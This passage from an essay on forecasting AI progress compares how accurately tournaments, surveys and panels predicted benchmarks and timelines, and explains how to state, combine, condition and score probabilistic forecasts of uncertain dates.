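|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
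| The score AI reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four outcomes came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. The improvement surprised both groups, but it surprised the group that organizers had selected for its accuracy more.

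The same people, who had underestimated progress in AI, overestimated it in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. So these forecasters did not underrate new technology in general. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their better result on AI may therefore be partly due to enthusiasm as well as knowledge.

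As the theory predicts, the median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasts, by about one standard deviation. But individuals did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The pooled forecasts did not beat the trend rule either, and there is only weak evidence that they beat the no-change rule. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the questions suited these rules, because many were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities.

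Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. Accuracy did not correlate significantly with people's estimates of long-run risk. The most accurate short-run forecasters disagreed with one another about the long run roughly as much as everyone else did, so a reader could not have settled on a long-run view by following them.

### One year ahead

The website AI Digest surveyed 421 people around the end of 2024 about what AI would achieve in 2025. Epoch AI describes them as mostly junior people with some experience in AI. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

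| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 is an expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
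| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The group forecast the benchmarks well. Two forecasts were almost exact, though the group expected too much progress on SWE-bench Verified. Pooling also helped against that kind of error. In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, two of the group's forecasters report that RE-Bench was their worst question because they had predicted faster progress than occurred.

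The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast involved some luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast from before the announcement was around 30% too low, and the median from after it was around 10% too high. These errors partly canceled, as Page's theorem describes, but a different mix of early and late answers would have made the pooled forecast less accurate.

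The revenue forecasts show how an error can spread through a whole pool. The survey gave respondents a current figure of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, but by the end of that year the figure was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple, when it grew 4.8-fold. Tripling the correct starting figure would have given $19.2 billion, which was still too low. Another thousand respondents would not have helped, because they would have seen the same outdated number and probably applied a similar growth rate.

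Some respondents also gave 80% intervals. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these intervals contained the answer, so they were fairly well calibrated. Only 58% of the revenue intervals contained the answer.

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the benchmarks slightly less accurately than people who expected it later, but the difference was well within chance. As in the 2022 tournament, accuracy over one year was little help in choosing between long-run dates. Ajeya Cotra had come third of the 421, but her software forecasts for 2026 soon proved too slow.

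### A standing panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks the same people new questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports on the first rounds, with 339 experts. About half of the variation in their forecasts came from each person's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between people. If so, a single expert's range, even an honest one, would be only about 70% as wide as the whole panel's (1/√2 ≈ 0.7).

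In late 2025 the panel forecast AI's best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out in the comments that the set had only 15 problems. Earlier models had together solved three, and GPT-5.2 solved five. One score on so few problems shouldn't be given too much weight, but the median expert had still expected that score to take five years.

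The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey in which panelists forecast METR's longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

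Starting from 1.5 hours in late April, METR's old trend of a doubling every seven months gives 3.4 hours at the end of December, almost exactly the median forecasts of the experts and superforecasters. The faster trend since 2023, a doubling every 131 days, gives about 5.8 hours. The panelists made their forecasts more than a year after METR had first suggested that growth was faster. They may not have extrapolated the old trend, but medians this close to it suggest that many gave the faster one little weight.

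For later years, many of them forecast shorter horizons than the old trend implied. The median forecast for reaching an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. The old trend, a doubling every seven months, would have reached eight hours in September 2027.

In a pilot study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, forecasters estimated the chance that, in the next few years, AI would make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold rise in pace. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% when they assumed that AI had come to outperform human researchers on month-long projects. METR's central estimate for Anthropic, a twofold rise, would fall short of threefold even if it applied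 to every company.

### All tasks and all occupations

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that has run four surveys of researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 researchers in October 2023. AI Impacts ran the next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, gives its main results.

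Each survey described human-level AI in two ways. In the first, unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the second, machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply. The table shows the date by which each had a 50% chance of happening in the pooled forecast.

| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | – | – |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
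| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The forecast date for every occupation should therefore be no later than the date for every task, yet it is decades later every time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) suggests that full automation of labor also requires companies to put the machines to work. But the survey's instructions tell people to consider what is feasible and ignore adoption (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey aren't sure why the gap is so large.

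Different respondents answered the two questions, so the gap doesn't mean that anyone contradicted themselves. Perhaps "all tasks" makes people think of AI in general, while "all occupations" makes them think of surgeons and plumbers. The change of wording moves the 2024 date by 56 years, whereas eight years of AI progress moved the "all tasks" date by 19 years.

The form of the question has a smaller effect. AI Impacts asks some people for the year in which the chance of an event reaches a given percentage, and asks others for the chance that it happens by a given year. The second form tends to produce later dates. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such effects shift dates by 10 to 15 years for the same definition.

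The headline year also depends on the analysis. Each respondent gives only three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts therefore have to fit a probability curve to each respondent's answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgment. When he pools the answers to the two wordings from the 2023 survey, he gets a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2048 and 80% by 2103. This range describes the researchers' answers much better than a single year does.

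LEAP's researchers had a different wording problem. They asked panelists what share of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of events, but their first report presented the average answer, 23%, as the average expert's chance of rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, points out the mistake. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. That panelist should answer LEAP's question with 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%.

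The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its text. It defended the question, arguing that a vote in 2030 can settle which forecasts were accurate, whereas people might never agree on whether progress was "rapid". That is a reasonable aim, but the three scenarios took more than three pages to describe, and at least one superforecaster admitted to misreading the question. Nobody can tell how many panelists answered the simpler question they expected instead of the one they were asked.

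### When would AI solve a famous problem in mathematics?

OpenAI's solution of a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 allows a comparison of several pools on nearly the same event.

| Forecasters | When they answered | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | AI solves a major open problem, such as a Millennium problem | Median of about 2054 |
| LEAP experts | 2025 | AI solves a Millennium problem or gives substantial help | 60% by 2040 |
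| Metaculus forecasters | June 2026 | AI working alone solves one, and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof | Median of December 2035 |

The AI researchers' median forecast was almost three decades away, but the event happened in less than two years. A late median usually makes an early event unlikely, though it doesn't rule one out. If the chance had been the same every year, a median wait of 29 years would have implied about a 4% chance of a solution by September 2026. That is close to Todd's 7% by the end of 2027.

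LEAP's forecast did better, since a 60% chance by 2040 is compatible with a solution in 2026. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) drew only 17 forecasters, who gave a 26.5% chance of a date before 2030. The question also requires publication in a journal, which could come years after the proof. The forecasters might therefore have expected a proof much sooner than 2035, and the question might stay open long after most people consider the problem settled.

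### Pools that disagree with each other

Metaculus has also long run a forecast of when general AI will arrive. According to TechBullion, the median was about 50 years away in 2020 and stood at 2033 in early 2026, with a 25% chance by 2029. TechBullion is not a careful source, and it gives the result of the 2023 survey as 2040 when the median was 2047. But Sarma and colleagues describe a similar drop on Metaculus, from 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025, which would be around 2030.

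When a pool's median moves by almost 40 years in six years, either the forecasters learned a great deal or their original median was far off. Rapid progress since 2020 justified a large move, but that doesn't make 2033 right, since general AI has not arrived and forecasters can overreact as well as underreact. Metaculus shows the current pooled forecast next to the box where people enter their own, so newcomers can drift towards it, which makes their errors more correlated.

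In 2026, a reader who wanted "the" pooled date for human-level AI could choose among these.

| Pool | Asked in | Date with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| AI Digest respondents | Around the end of 2024 | 2030 |
| AI Impacts researchers, "all tasks" | December 2024 | 2042 |
| Metaculus | Early 2026 | 2033 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 2047, if it comes before 2100 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

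The definitions differ, and LEAP's dates are earlier than they would otherwise be because they assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Its median expert gave that an 80% chance and, assuming it happens, gave 2050 as the median date and 2065 as the date with a 75% chance. Without the assumption, the date with a 50% chance is roughly 2057.

The dates in the first two rows differ by 12 years because different people answered, not because the definitions differed. AI Digest and AI Impacts used the same description of human-level AI at about the same time. AI Digest found its respondents mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, which attract people who expect AI to matter soon. AI Impacts wrote to published researchers at 19,874 addresses, and 10% replied. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, since those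 companies now publish less.

The choice of respondents matters especially for forecasts of a new phase. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. Twenty-five interviews are too few to show how common either view is, but the difference suggests that a survey organizer could shift the pooled date by changing the mix of academics and company researchers.

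### The shared lean

Pooled forecasts from the 2022 tournament, the LEAP panel and the researchers' forecast for mathematics mostly underestimated AI progress. The AI Digest respondents were a partial exception, since they forecast most benchmarks well but greatly underestimated revenue. Company leaders tended to overestimate progress slightly, so their forecasts would have moved the pooled ones closer to the actual results, but few of them were included.

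The split into bias, information and noise would predict this pattern. Taking the median removed much of the noise, as the gain of one standard deviation in 2022 shows. The remaining error was largely a bias that most members shared, with some missing information about unreleased models. If a hundred people's forecasts scatter by 6 years around a date that is 4 years late, the pooled forecast will still be about 4 years late.

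The lean probably comes partly from habits that work well in other fields. In geopolitics, most of the dramatic changes people discuss don't happen by the deadline, so a forecaster who starts from "no change" and adjusts a little will usually do well. The same habit fails when a quantity doubles several times within the forecast period. Todd describes making a related mistake in his own forecasts by not fully appreciating that, on a logarithmic scale, a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%. Someone who thinks in percentage points will see almost no progress until the score is already climbing steeply.

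Moving pooled dates modestly earlier to correct for the lean seems justified for questions about the next year or so, and LEAP's members have begun to make this correction themselves. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the average rating rose in both groups, with about twice the increase among superforecasters, who had started lower.

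The case for a correction is much weaker for the date of a further speed-up. Almost all the evidence of a lean comes from questions that closed between 2024 and 2026, when progress was unusually fast. The respondents who overshot on FrontierMath after o3 show how quickly people can overcorrect. The pools on climate technology forecast dates that were too early, as did many AI researchers in the 1960s. A pooled date for the next speed-up is still probably more accurate than a randomly chosen person's date, but agreement among the forecasters is weak evidence that it is right, because they could all be extending the same outdated trend.

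## How should uncertainty about the date be written down?

A pooled date is still a single year, which leaves out most of what forecasters believe. For example, "takeoff starts in 2028" doesn't define takeoff, and the person who says it could be nearly certain or could give 2028 a 15% chance. Five steps turn such a claim into a forecast that people can compare and check.

### From a vague claim to a checkable forecast

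The forecaster first names a measure and a threshold. Mowshowitz lists six things that people mean by AI timelines, including the time until AI has some ability, until it changes the physical world, and until people can no longer alter the course of events. A threshold such as "twice as fast" needs a baseline. ETV Bharat reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, when the faster trend had already begun, whereas METR used the period before that trend as its baseline.

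Making a threshold easier to check can make it less relevant. *Broad timelines* (Ord, 2026) forecasts the arrival of AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the pace of science and technology. A reader objected that people could argue for years about whether AI had become able to take over. Ord replied that a checkable threshold, such as AI that can replace 99% of remote jobs, makes the date depend on the last 1%, which hardly matters for his purpose. Both have a point, so it seems best to forecast something checkable and say separately how closely it tracks the outcome people care about.

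The second step is to write a resolution criterion. It should specify the data, who decides the outcome, what happens if the data are discontinued, and whether "by 2028" means the start or the end of that year. The third step is to state the forecast's conditions, such as no government ban.

It makes sense to give probabilities only after the first three steps. The fourth step is to give several quantiles, meaning the dates by which the chance of the event reaches 10%, 25% and so on. The fifth is to state the remaining probability that the event comes much later or never, so that the forecaster doesn't assign all the probability to the years that are easy to imagine. The table applies the five steps to the claim about 2028, with invented percentages.

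| Step | "Takeoff starts in 2028", rewritten |
|---|---|
| Measure and threshold | The best public ECI score rises at least twice as fast as its 2023–2025 average in each of two consecutive 12-month periods. The start date is the first day of the first period. |
| Resolution criterion | Epoch AI's published scores decide, one month after the second period ends. If Epoch AI has stopped publishing them, the forecast is void. |
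| Conditions | No law or agreement between companies limits the training of new models for more than six months. |
| Quantiles | 10% by the end of 2027, 25% by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2030, 75% by the end of 2037 |
| Much later or never | 25%, of which 10% is for never |

The rule requires two fast periods because a single strong model could produce one. As a result, if the faster phase starts at the end of 2028, nobody can confirm it under this rule until January 2031.

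In this version, 2028 is still the most likely year, with a 15% chance, but there is a 75% chance that the new phase starts later or not at all, which few people would have guessed from the original claim.

Five numbers may be too many for some audiences. A reader of Ord's essay suggested giving three, the 25%, 50% and 75% dates, because American universities publish admitted students' test scores in a similar way. Another reader doubted that most of his friends would understand even three dates. For them, Ord proposed saying that leading forecasters can't rule it out before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040.

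### Why the late side is longer

The early quantiles in the table are close together and the late ones are far apart. Most sensible forecasts of this kind have that shape, because the event can't come before today but could come decades from now.

Uncertainty about speed has the same effect. If each doubling of the time horizon takes half the usual 7 months, the tenth comes 35 months earlier, but if each takes twice the usual time, the tenth comes 70 months later. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said that growth in computing power and staff will likely slow, which spreads the late dates over even more years.

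In March 2026, Ord described Daniel Kokotajlo's then-current forecast of when AI would match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's own forecast, for a different milestone, had a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

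If a forecast has a long right tail, its mode, median and mean are different dates. Suppose the median wait, m, is four years from the end of 2026, and the logarithm of the wait follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation, σ, of 1. The mode is then m × e^(−σ²), or about 1.5 years (mid-2028), and the mean is m × e^(σ²/2), or about 6.6 years (mid-2033).

| Summary | Wait | Date | Chance that the event has happened by then |
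|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 1.5 years | Mid-2028 | 16% |
| Median | 4 years | End of 2030 | 50% |
| Mean | 6.6 years | Summer 2033 | 69% |

Someone with one set of beliefs could honestly give any of these dates. The mean is the least useful, because a few very late dates can move it a long way, and any chance of "never" makes it infinite. The median is still a finite date as long as the chance of "never" is below 50%.

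Scenarios tend to give dates that are too early for a related reason. A writer who always asks what is most likely to happen next gives every step its most likely duration, but a step can run over that duration by much more than it can run under, since it can't take less than zero time. Suppose a scenario has three independent steps in sequence, each with a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking four. The scenario will show all three finishing in three years, but the chance of that is only 22% (0.6³), and the median total is six years.

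The *AI 2027* scenario was built around a most likely (modal) year, and *Introducing AI 2027* advised readers to think of it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. A co-author of the scenario later argued, in the comments on Ord's essay, that a modal year is a fair choice if it lies between about the 15th and 85th percentiles and the writers are open about it. They were open about it, but newspapers still compared the year with later medians.

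The AI Futures Project distinguishes the median arrival date from the date its model gives when every input is set to its median. The two can differ significantly, so "the model's median" is ambiguous unless the forecaster says which date they mean.

Ord thinks most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened. If so, forecasters who publish only their most likely year will usually look wrong, even if their full probability distribution is good.

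### Combining models that disagree

Forecasters often have several models and don't know which to trust. They can give each model a weight, which is the probability that it is the right one, and average the chances that the models give for each date. The result is a mixture. Suppose a forecaster gives weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 to three models. The mixture's chance of the event by year 2 is

0.4 × 50% + 0.4 × 15% + 0.2 × 3% = 26.6%

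and the other columns work the same way.

| Model | Weight | By year 2 | By year 5 | By year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.4 | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| Middle | 0.4 | 15% | 50% | 80% |
| Slow | 0.2 | 3% | 15% | 35% |
| Mixture | | 27% | 55% | 77% |

Averaging the models' medians instead gives a single number that leaves out how widely the forecasts are spread. The fast model's median is 2 years and the middle model's is 5. If the slow model's is 15, the weighted average is 5.8 years. That is close to the mixture's own median of about four and a half years, but "about six years" leaves out a 27% chance that the event comes within two years and a 23% chance that it takes more than ten. A ministry that needs three years to prepare and relied on that figure would wrongly conclude that it had plenty of time.

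The averaged date also depends heavily on the slow model's median, the part of the forecast that matters least for the next decade. If that median were 40 years instead of 15, the average would rise to almost 11 years, even though every probability in the table could stay the same.

The mixture can also answer questions about later decisions. If year 2 passes without the event, the chance that it comes by year 5 is

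(55 − 26.6) / (100 − 26.6) ≈ 39%

Calculating this chance separately for each model and then averaging with the original weights gives 43%. That is too high, because two uneventful years are evidence against the fast model.

The weights are a matter of judgment, so it helps to try others. Swapping the weights of the fast and slow models changes the mixture's chances to 17%, 42% and 65%. The models could also all be wrong together. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. All the methods relied on evidence of the same recent acceleration. A mixture of them alone would give late dates almost no probability, so it would need an extra component for the possibility that the acceleration fades or that METR misjudged it.

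### Three dates instead of one

*My AI Opinions* (Alexander, 2026) gives a real forecast in this form. Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In June 2026 he gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The table treats each date as the end of that year. Its last column gives the chance per year that AGI arrives, if it hasn't already.

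| Period | Probability | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 to 2027 | 25% | About 17% |
| 2028 to 2034 | 25% | About 6% |
| 2035 to 2045 | 25% | About 6% |
| After 2045 or never | 25% | – |

The date "2034" alone doesn't show how uncertain Alexander was. He thought AGI was as likely to arrive within about 18 months as in the following seven years, and he gave a one-in-four chance that it would arrive after 2045 or never, partly because he might be "fundamentally wrong about everything".

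The three dates also imply that the yearly chance falls by about two-thirds after 2027. That fits two of his reasons, that recursive self-improvement could speed progress up and that a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028 could slow it down. He may not have intended so sharp a drop, but because he gave quantiles, he and his readers can see it and ask whether he believes it.

His definition leaves open whether 90% refers to the jobs of 2026 or to those that exist when the forecast is checked. A resolution criterion would have to specify which, because AI will probably create new kinds of knowledge work.

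Alexander forecasts later stages in years after AGI. He gives a 25% chance that AI will be obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields within a year of AGI, 50% within four years and 75% within ten. Adding four years to his median date for AGI gives 2038, but that is the median date for such AI only if an early AGI always comes with a short gap and a late one with a long gap. If the length of the gap is unrelated to when AGI arrives, the median is later, because a long wait for AGI or a long gap after it is enough to push the date past 2038.

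### Dates that depend on decisions

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to improve AI more slowly. Amodei argued that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risks, if companies used the time well. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported him. The delay Amodei hoped for is about as long as the whole spread between the dates that Lifland and colleagues' methods gave two months later. Whether companies slow down could therefore affect the date as much as which method is right.

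Lifland and colleagues forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". This is a conditional forecast of how quickly the technology could advance. An unconditional forecast would also have to account for the chance that people decide to slow it down.

The rewritten forecast for 2028 was conditional too. It gave a 25% chance of a new phase by the end of 2028 and 50% by the end of 2030, if nobody limited training. Suppose there is a 30% chance that somebody does, and that the chances are then only 10% and 25%. The unconditional chance by the end of 2028 is

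0.7 × 25% + 0.3 × 10% = 20.5%

and by the end of 2030 it is 42.5%. The same person now has a median later than 2030 without having changed any belief about technology.

The condition needs to be defined as carefully as the event. Amodei writes that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress. He wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. A forecaster would have to decide whether one company spending two more months on testing counts as a deliberate slowdown. Singh reports that Amodei also proposed a possible "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, to be part of global talks. An effective limit below twice the old pace would prevent the new phase for as long as the limit lasted.

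"Assuming no slowdown" could refer to the futures in which governments happen not to step in, or to what would happen if they promised never to. Suppose progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and governments would step in with a 60% chance if it were fast and a 10% chance if it were slow. Among the futures in which nobody steps in, progress is fast only 31% of the time, because governments step in mostly when it is fast. If governments promised never to step in, the chance of fast progress would be 50%. A government that wants to know what would happen without its intervention needs the 50% figure.

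Sarma and colleagues think officials have underused forecasts partly because they can't see from an unconditional probability how their choices would affect the outcome. An official who hears that an event has a 20% chance doesn't know whether a treaty would lower that to 5% or leave it at 20%. The researchers recommend asking how the date would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices. The answers are more useful but harder to check, since only one of the choices will be made.

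### Forecasts that change the outcome

People also react to forecasts. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed AI up, while pessimistic ones can discourage investment. Their example of a forecast that helped make itself true is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Gordon Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Chip companies based their shared plans on it, and each feared falling behind the others if it didn't keep to the predicted pace.

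A forecast can also make itself wrong by changing what people do. Lifland and colleagues used their forecast to argue that companies and governments should urgently pause or slow the most advanced AI development. If they succeeded, people who remembered only the year would think the forecast was wrong, although it had assumed no slowdown. An investor or a rival company might instead conclude from the same forecast that they need to hurry.

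In principle, a forecaster can allow for these reactions. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening if nobody publishes a forecast, and people take precautions that lower the chance by 3 percentage points for every 10 points in the published forecast. A published forecast of 60% would be too high, because the precautions would lower the chance to 42%. If the forecaster published 46% instead, the chance would fall to about 46%, so that forecast would be accurate.

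Nobody knows how strongly people will react to a forecast, or even in which direction. It is more honest to publish the conditional forecast and a separate probability that people will act on it. Otherwise, a forecaster who lowers a number because they hope people will take precautions may give people less reason to take them.

### Do exact percentages pretend to knowledge?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still find the numbers absurd. A figure such as 37% is an opinion, not a frequency calculated from many civilizations that developed AI. Sarma and colleagues rate predictions of specific dates among the least robust signals about AI, because they have no track record and depend heavily on uncertain inputs. Ord imagines a policymaker who studies Kokotajlo's distribution and concludes that he has "no idea when it will happen". Ord thinks this undersells the forecast but is a much better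 summary than "four years".

The objection is right about the decimals. A published forecast should round the mixture's 26.6% to "about 25%" or, better, give a range. Changing the weights produced results from 17% to 27%, so "roughly 15–30% within two years" would be fair. Lifland and colleagues gave such a range, 35–65%, for the chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028.

Leaving out a numerical probability would be worse. "It could well happen by 2028" still implies a probability, but each reader has to guess it, and nobody can later say whether the speaker was right.

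A range of probabilities is often enough to make a decision. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $10 million if a new phase began by the end of 2028. On average, it pays for itself if the chance of that is above 10%. If the estimated range is 15–40%, the exact figure doesn't affect the decision, because the whole range is above 10%. A range of 5–20% includes figures on both sides of 10%, so more research could be worth paying for. Ranges can also mislead, so a forecaster should say whether the two ends represent different people's estimates or one person's doubts. A range as wide as 5–95% is unlikely to be wrong, but it gives readers almost no information.

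Another reply to the sceptic is to rely less on the date and choose plans that work across many dates. Mowshowitz writes that a good plan has to work if the crucial events come in 2027 and also if they come later. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments build technical expertise and the ability to test AI systems, which would be useful in 2030 or 2050. They also warn against assuming that every precaution does little harm if it turns out to be unnecessary. Badly designed rules can favor large companies over small ones and discourage research, and the inventions lost as a result can't be counted.

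Uncertainty also doesn't justify choosing the most comfortable date. One mistake listed in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) is treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and acts as if it won't.

People who accept a wide range of dates can still disagree about which ones to prepare for. One commenter on Ord's essay argued that most people should focus on early dates, because early arrival would be more dangerous and work to prepare for it tends to remain useful if AI comes later. In an interview with Wiblin, Ord agreed that such work has special advantages and said that governments still do too little of it. But he rejected the advice that everyone should work only on projects that produce results soon.

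His example is a book, which takes about five years to have an effect. He gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. At 25%, it would keep 75%, and his decision would probably be the same. Someone with Kokotajlo's median of 2030 would put the chance above 50%, which is a large enough difference to matter for the decision.

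## How is a forecast scored and revised when the event happens only once?

Once a forecaster writes down a probability and a resolution criterion, anyone can score the forecast after the deadline. It is much harder to judge the forecaster's skill from one score, and a new phase of AI progress may produce only one.

### Two scores for a yes-or-no forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is a perfect score and 1 is the worst possible. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and scores closer to zero are better.

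In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached it. The table also shows the scores both groups would have had if AI had failed.

| | Forecast of 2.3% | Forecast of 8.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, event happened | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Logarithmic score, event happened | −3.8 | −2.5 |
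| Brier score, event did not happen | 0.0005 | 0.007 |
| Logarithmic score, event did not happen | −0.02 | −0.09 |

Both groups scored badly, but the experts scored better than the superforecasters. If AI had failed, the superforecasters would have scored slightly better. Over many similar questions, the experts' forecast of 8.6% would score better if more than about 5% of the events happened.

Both rules reward honesty, because forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Suppose someone believes an event has a 30% chance and reports p. The expected Brier score is

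0.3 × (1 − p)² + 0.7 × p² = (p − 0.3)² + 0.21

which is lowest when p is 30%. The squaring matters. If the penalty were just the distance between forecast and outcome, this person would expect a penalty of 0.42 for honestly reporting 30% and only 0.30 for reporting zero. The expected logarithmic score, 0.3 × ln(p) + 0.7 × ln(1 − p), is also best at 30%.

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most for forecasts near 0% or 100%. If an event happens, the Brier score is almost the same for someone who gave it a 1% chance (0.98) as for someone who gave it 0.01% (0.9998). Their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −9.2, and anyone who called the event impossible scores minus infinity. This heavier penalty seems fair for questions about AI, where people have dismissed things that happened soon afterwards.

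### Scoring a whole distribution of dates

For a forecast spread over many dates, the usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − H(t))² dt

F(t) is the probability the forecaster gave to the event happening by time t. H(t) is 0 before the event happens and 1 afterwards. The formula adds up the Brier scores for every question of the form "Will it have happened by time t?", so it rewards honesty for the same reason as the Brier score does. A lower score is better. If a forecaster is certain of one date, the score is the number of years between that date and the event.

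The next table uses a yearly version. One person is certain in 2026 that the event will come in 2028. Another gives it a 10% chance of coming by the end of 2027, 25% by the end of 2028, 40% by the end of 2029, 50% by the end of 2030, 55% by the end of 2031 and 60% by the end of 2032.

| Event happens in | Certain of 2028 | Spread-out forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 2029 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2030 | 2 | 0.8 |
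| 2031 | 3 | 0.8 |
| After 2032 or never | 5 | 1.1 |

The confident person scores better if the event comes in 2028 and almost ties if it comes a year later. But someone who holds the spread-out beliefs would expect a penalty of 1.3 from reporting them, 2.8 from claiming to be sure of 2028, and 2.1 from naming the best single year. Scoring has to stop at some point, here the end of 2032, because any probability on "never" would otherwise add a penalty for every year after the event.

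Scoring can begin before the event happens. If 2028 ends without it, the confident person has a penalty of 1 and the other has 0.07.

### Why one outcome can't show calibration

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster sees one in ten of their 10% events happen, so a single event tells us little about whether the 10% was right. If the events a forecaster puts at 10% really happen 20% of the time, it would take about 36 independent forecasts before the expected gap between the forecast and the observed frequency reached two standard errors. The four AI questions in the 2022 tournament were not independent.

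Nobody will live through 36 new phases of AI progress, so people judge forecasters on questions that close sooner.

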